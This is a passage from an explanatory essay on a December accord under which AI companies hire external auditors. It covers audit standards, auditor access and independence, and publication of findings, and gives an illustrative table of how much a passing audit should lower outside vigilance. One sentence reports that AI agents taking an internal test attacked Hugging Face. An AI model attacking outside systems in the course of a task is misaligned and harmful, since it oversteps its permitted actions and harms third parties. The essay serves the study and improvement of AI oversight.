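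Officials also learned of many incidents from the companies themselves. These disclosures support the case for publication, but companies could stop making them. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, and two months later it temporarily lost the ability to offer the model to the public. A competitor could conclude that announcing less is safer. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more information about models that companies use internally.

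### What the auditors would have to see

The December announcement could eventually give outsiders a good reason to relax, depending on details that the companies hadn't settled by early December. They agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there was a standard to check against. The companies also said they would "aim" to hold a board meeting on compliance by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

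The value of an audit depends mostly on the standard used. Model Republic argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find that the company had followed it, because the framework was easy to follow. The finding would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic's models were safe. An auditor needs a standard that somebody other than the company has written or approved, and that requires results the company could fail to achieve.

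The auditors would also need to see more than the products on sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test, so an audit limited to released models would have missed them. At a minimum, auditors should be able to examine:

- unreleased models, including those that only staff use, with their refusals turned off for testing;
- records of what AI agents did during training and tests;
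- complete versions of the company's risk reports;
- employees, in private, and the warnings they have given to managers.

Access to unredacted reports and conversations with employees would each have helped in a recent case. METR needed the unredacted August Risk Report to calculate that Anthropic was almost at its threshold for automated AI research. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. An auditor who had spoken to those employees might have learned of the weakness in time.

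Giving auditors access isn't enough if the company can replace an auditor who gives it bad news. Each signatory hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform. AI companies could adopt similar reforms even without a law, for example by letting an independent body assign their auditors.

Outsiders need to know what the auditors found. A useful public report would list the models and safeguards tested, the failures as well as the successes, and anything the auditor asked for and didn't get. The auditor should be able to withhold details that would help attackers, but the company shouldn't be able to veto the conclusions. If an auditor finds an urgent danger, a public report may come too late, so the auditor should be free to tell the government at once.

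The earlier model can be used to estimate roughly how much an audit could justify relaxing outside vigilance. As before, the reader thinks a company is equally likely to be careful (catching 60% of its flaws) or careless (catching 40%), and outsiders start by catching 40% of the flaws the company misses. The table compares an easy audit with a demanding one, using invented pass rates.

| | Easy audit | Demanding audit |
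|---|---|---|
| Careful companies that pass | 95% | 90% |
| Careless companies that pass | 85% | 20% |
| Chance that a company is careful after it passes | 53% | 82% |
| Share of remaining flaws that outsiders must still catch to keep the expected risk at 3.0% | 39% | 31% |

Passing the easy audit justifies almost no drop in vigilance, while passing the demanding one justifies a drop of about nine percentage points. Even then, outsiders should relax only about the dangers the audit covered. Both calculations assume the public learns the result. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish. If the reports stay there, outsiders will know only that all six companies hired an auditor, and will not be able to tell from that which companies are careful.
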